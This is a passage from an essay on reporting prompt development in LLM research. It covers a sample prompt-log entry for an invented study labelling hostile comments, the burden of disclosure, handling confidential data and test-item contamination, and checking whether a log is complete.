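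The researchers ran the rejected finalists on the 10,000 comments only after choosing version 9, so the differences between the newspapers could not influence the choice. Readers can check this by comparing the date of the freeze with the log. Running all five finalists takes 50,000 calls, compared with 10,000 for version 9 alone. If that is too expensive, the researchers could run the rejected finalists on a random 1,000 comments and compare them with version 9 on the same comments. That would add 4,000 calls instead of 40,000, but the comparison would be less precise.

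Without the sentence about unused versions, readers might assume that "1 to 7 points" covers all 12 versions. The other seven could have given a wider range, and a sceptic can check by running them from the supplement.

The disclosures need a few changes when a study is about the model itself. If the study compares several models, researchers should state which models they used to develop the prompt, as Anthropic did for its blackmail scenario, and whether they revised the prompt the same number of times for each model. A behaviour test may have no correct answers, so researchers would report how often the behaviour occurred under each version of the prompt, including versions that never produced it.

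### A minimal prompt log

Few people can reconstruct 12 versions from memory after several months. A prompt log is a dated record of every version, what the researcher inspected, what they changed and why. Baltes and colleagues suggest a changelog with entries such as "v2.0: added few-shot examples". That records the change but not what led to it. For the invented study, an entry could look like this:

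```text
Version:    9 (edited from version 8)
Date:       9 October 2026, 14:20
Model:      claude-sonnet-5, default settings
Inspected:  all 100 development comments, newspaper names hidden
Problem:    polite threats labelled "not hostile" (items 12, 31, 58, 90)
Change:     added to system prompt: "A threat is hostile even if
            it is politely worded."
Unchanged:  user prompt, settings, rules for reading the answer
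Result:     83 correct before, 86 after (5 corrected, 2 newly wrong)
Decision:   keep as a candidate
```

The researcher should write the "Problem" and "Change" lines before running the new version, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to describe the edit as a solution to whatever it happened to improve. The "Result" line has to cover all the development comments, because rerunning only the four missed threats would hide the two labels that became wrong. Those two errors are also a reason to check whether the new sentence is too broad.

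Logging rejected versions is just as important as logging accepted ones. If version 10 lowers accuracy and the researcher goes back to version 9, the log should record this and keep the text of version 10. Someone else may later find that version 10 works better with a different model, or that it would have changed the main result.

Software can fill in most of these lines. Version control systems such as Git save every change to a file with a date and a short message, and a script can add the model's name, the settings and the score. The researcher still has to write down what they noticed in the outputs and why they chose one solution over another. For AI agents, prompts may also appear in instruction files and tool descriptions, which Baltes and colleagues want researchers to report in as much detail as ordinary prompts. If these files are under version control, their history already shows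 how they changed.

### The burden on researchers

Reporting all this takes time and space. REFINE has 44 items and CHART has 39 subitems, and studies may also have to follow another checklist for their general design. Korn and colleagues suggest that page limits are one reason software engineering papers leave out details of their prompts. One committee member in their survey called the omission understandable but disappointing.

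The model disclosure takes up less than a third of a page and the log can go in a supplement, so page limits are a weak reason to leave out the prompt history altogether. Time is a more serious concern, especially for a small exploratory study. A researcher who tries three prompts on 20 comments to see whether a project is feasible doesn't need a polished log if they save the prompts. A full record is worth the time when the result will support a published claim.

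Asking for too much disclosure can also produce worse information. Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers not to expect a justification of every word, or an account that makes the process look more rational than it was. They are right, because many edits start as guesses, and "We tried this and it seemed to help" is more useful than an invented theory about why one verb works better than another. But their main test for reviewers is whether another team could use the same prompts in the same way, and a study can pass it without revealing that the researchers chose the prompt because of the result it gave. Reviewers need the prompt's history to apply the second test, which is whether possible biases are transparent.

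Openness can also put honest researchers at a disadvantage. A reviewer may distrust a paper that reports 12 prompt versions and accept one that mentions a single prompt, although the second researcher may have tried 30. Reviewers can reduce the incentive to underreport by asking every author for the number of versions and not treating a high number as a fault. Developing 12 versions on separate items and then measuring once on held-out items is less of a problem than choosing among three versions by the difference each shows between the newspapers.

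### Confidential data and test items

Prompts sometimes contain material that researchers are not allowed to publish, such as patient records or a company's code. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept a redacted or representative prompt in such cases. Baltes and colleagues recommend replacing names and proprietary code with placeholders and marking every place where the published version differs from the original.

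In many annotation studies, the items contain confidential text but the rubric can be public. The researcher can then publish the system prompt and the user prompt template, with a placeholder for the patient's record. Few-shot examples are harder to publish, because they may come from real patients and can strongly influence the answers. The researcher could publish invented replacements, but should then also run the prompt with them and report how much the results change, since the published prompt would not be the one that produced the findings.

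Confidentiality is a better reason for withholding details of the system being studied than of the instruments used to study it. Baltes and colleagues consider it legitimate to evaluate a commercial product whose inner workings are secret, although the contribution is weaker, but they insist on full disclosure of scientific instruments. By this standard, a researcher can test a company's chatbot without knowing its system prompt, but has to publish the prompt of the LLM judge that graded the chatbot's answers.

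The log can create a privacy problem if it contains whole outputs. Deleting a patient's name from the current file does not remove it from the earlier versions Git has saved. It is safer to use item numbers from the beginning and keep the texts in a protected database, as the sample entry does.

Publishing test items carries a different risk, because developers may later include them in a model's training data. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect by adding test items to the training data of a model that detects software vulnerabilities. The model's F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 when they included 20% of the test items. Items that appear somewhere in training data collected from the internet may have a smaller effect than items a model is trained on repeatedly, but nobody outside the developer can easily check.

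This is a much stronger reason to protect the test items than to hide the prompts. A researcher can publish all 12 rubrics and the scores, and share the held-out comments with other scientists only on request. The researcher still needs to check the rubrics for examples copied from the test set. In a behaviour test, the prompt is often the test item, so publishing every draft of a scenario could spoil it for later models. The researcher might instead publish a few drafts, describe the rest and let an independent group inspect them.

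If the log has to stay private for a while, the researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of it when they freeze the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. When the researcher later releases the log, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the log since.

### Logs that leave things out

A hash cannot show that the log was complete. The researcher could have tried 20 prompts in a chat app, written down the best three and started the official log with those. Version control has the same limit, because researchers decide when to save a version. Git also lets them change dates and rewrite the history. Uploading each version to an outside archive makes later changes harder, but doesn't capture prompts that the researcher never saved.

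Automatic logging of API calls captures failed attempts that a person would have forgotten or considered too trivial to write down. The research team can send all its requests through one script that stores the time, both prompt fields, the settings and the answer. Mese and colleagues mention logging model interactions in an item on governance, but it is just as useful for tracing a prompt's development.

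The provider's usage records allow a rough check. In the invented study, 12 versions on 100 development comments take 1,200 calls, five versions on 250 selection comments take 1,250, and the held-out measurement takes 150. With the 50,000 calls for the main analysis, the total is 52,600. If the provider billed the account for 90,000, the researcher would need to explain the other 37,400. But one extra prompt on the development comments adds only 100 calls, which could easily be mistaken for requests repeated after connection errors. Prompts that the researcher tried from another account or on a local model would not appear in these records.

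So a log is most useful when researchers forget early attempts or sincerely believe that those attempts did not count. It also makes deception harder, because a false history has to match the dates, the saved outputs and the number of calls. A reader who still suspects that the researcher chose the prompt for its result can have someone else write a new rubric without seeing the outputs, and then apply it to new human-labeled comments.
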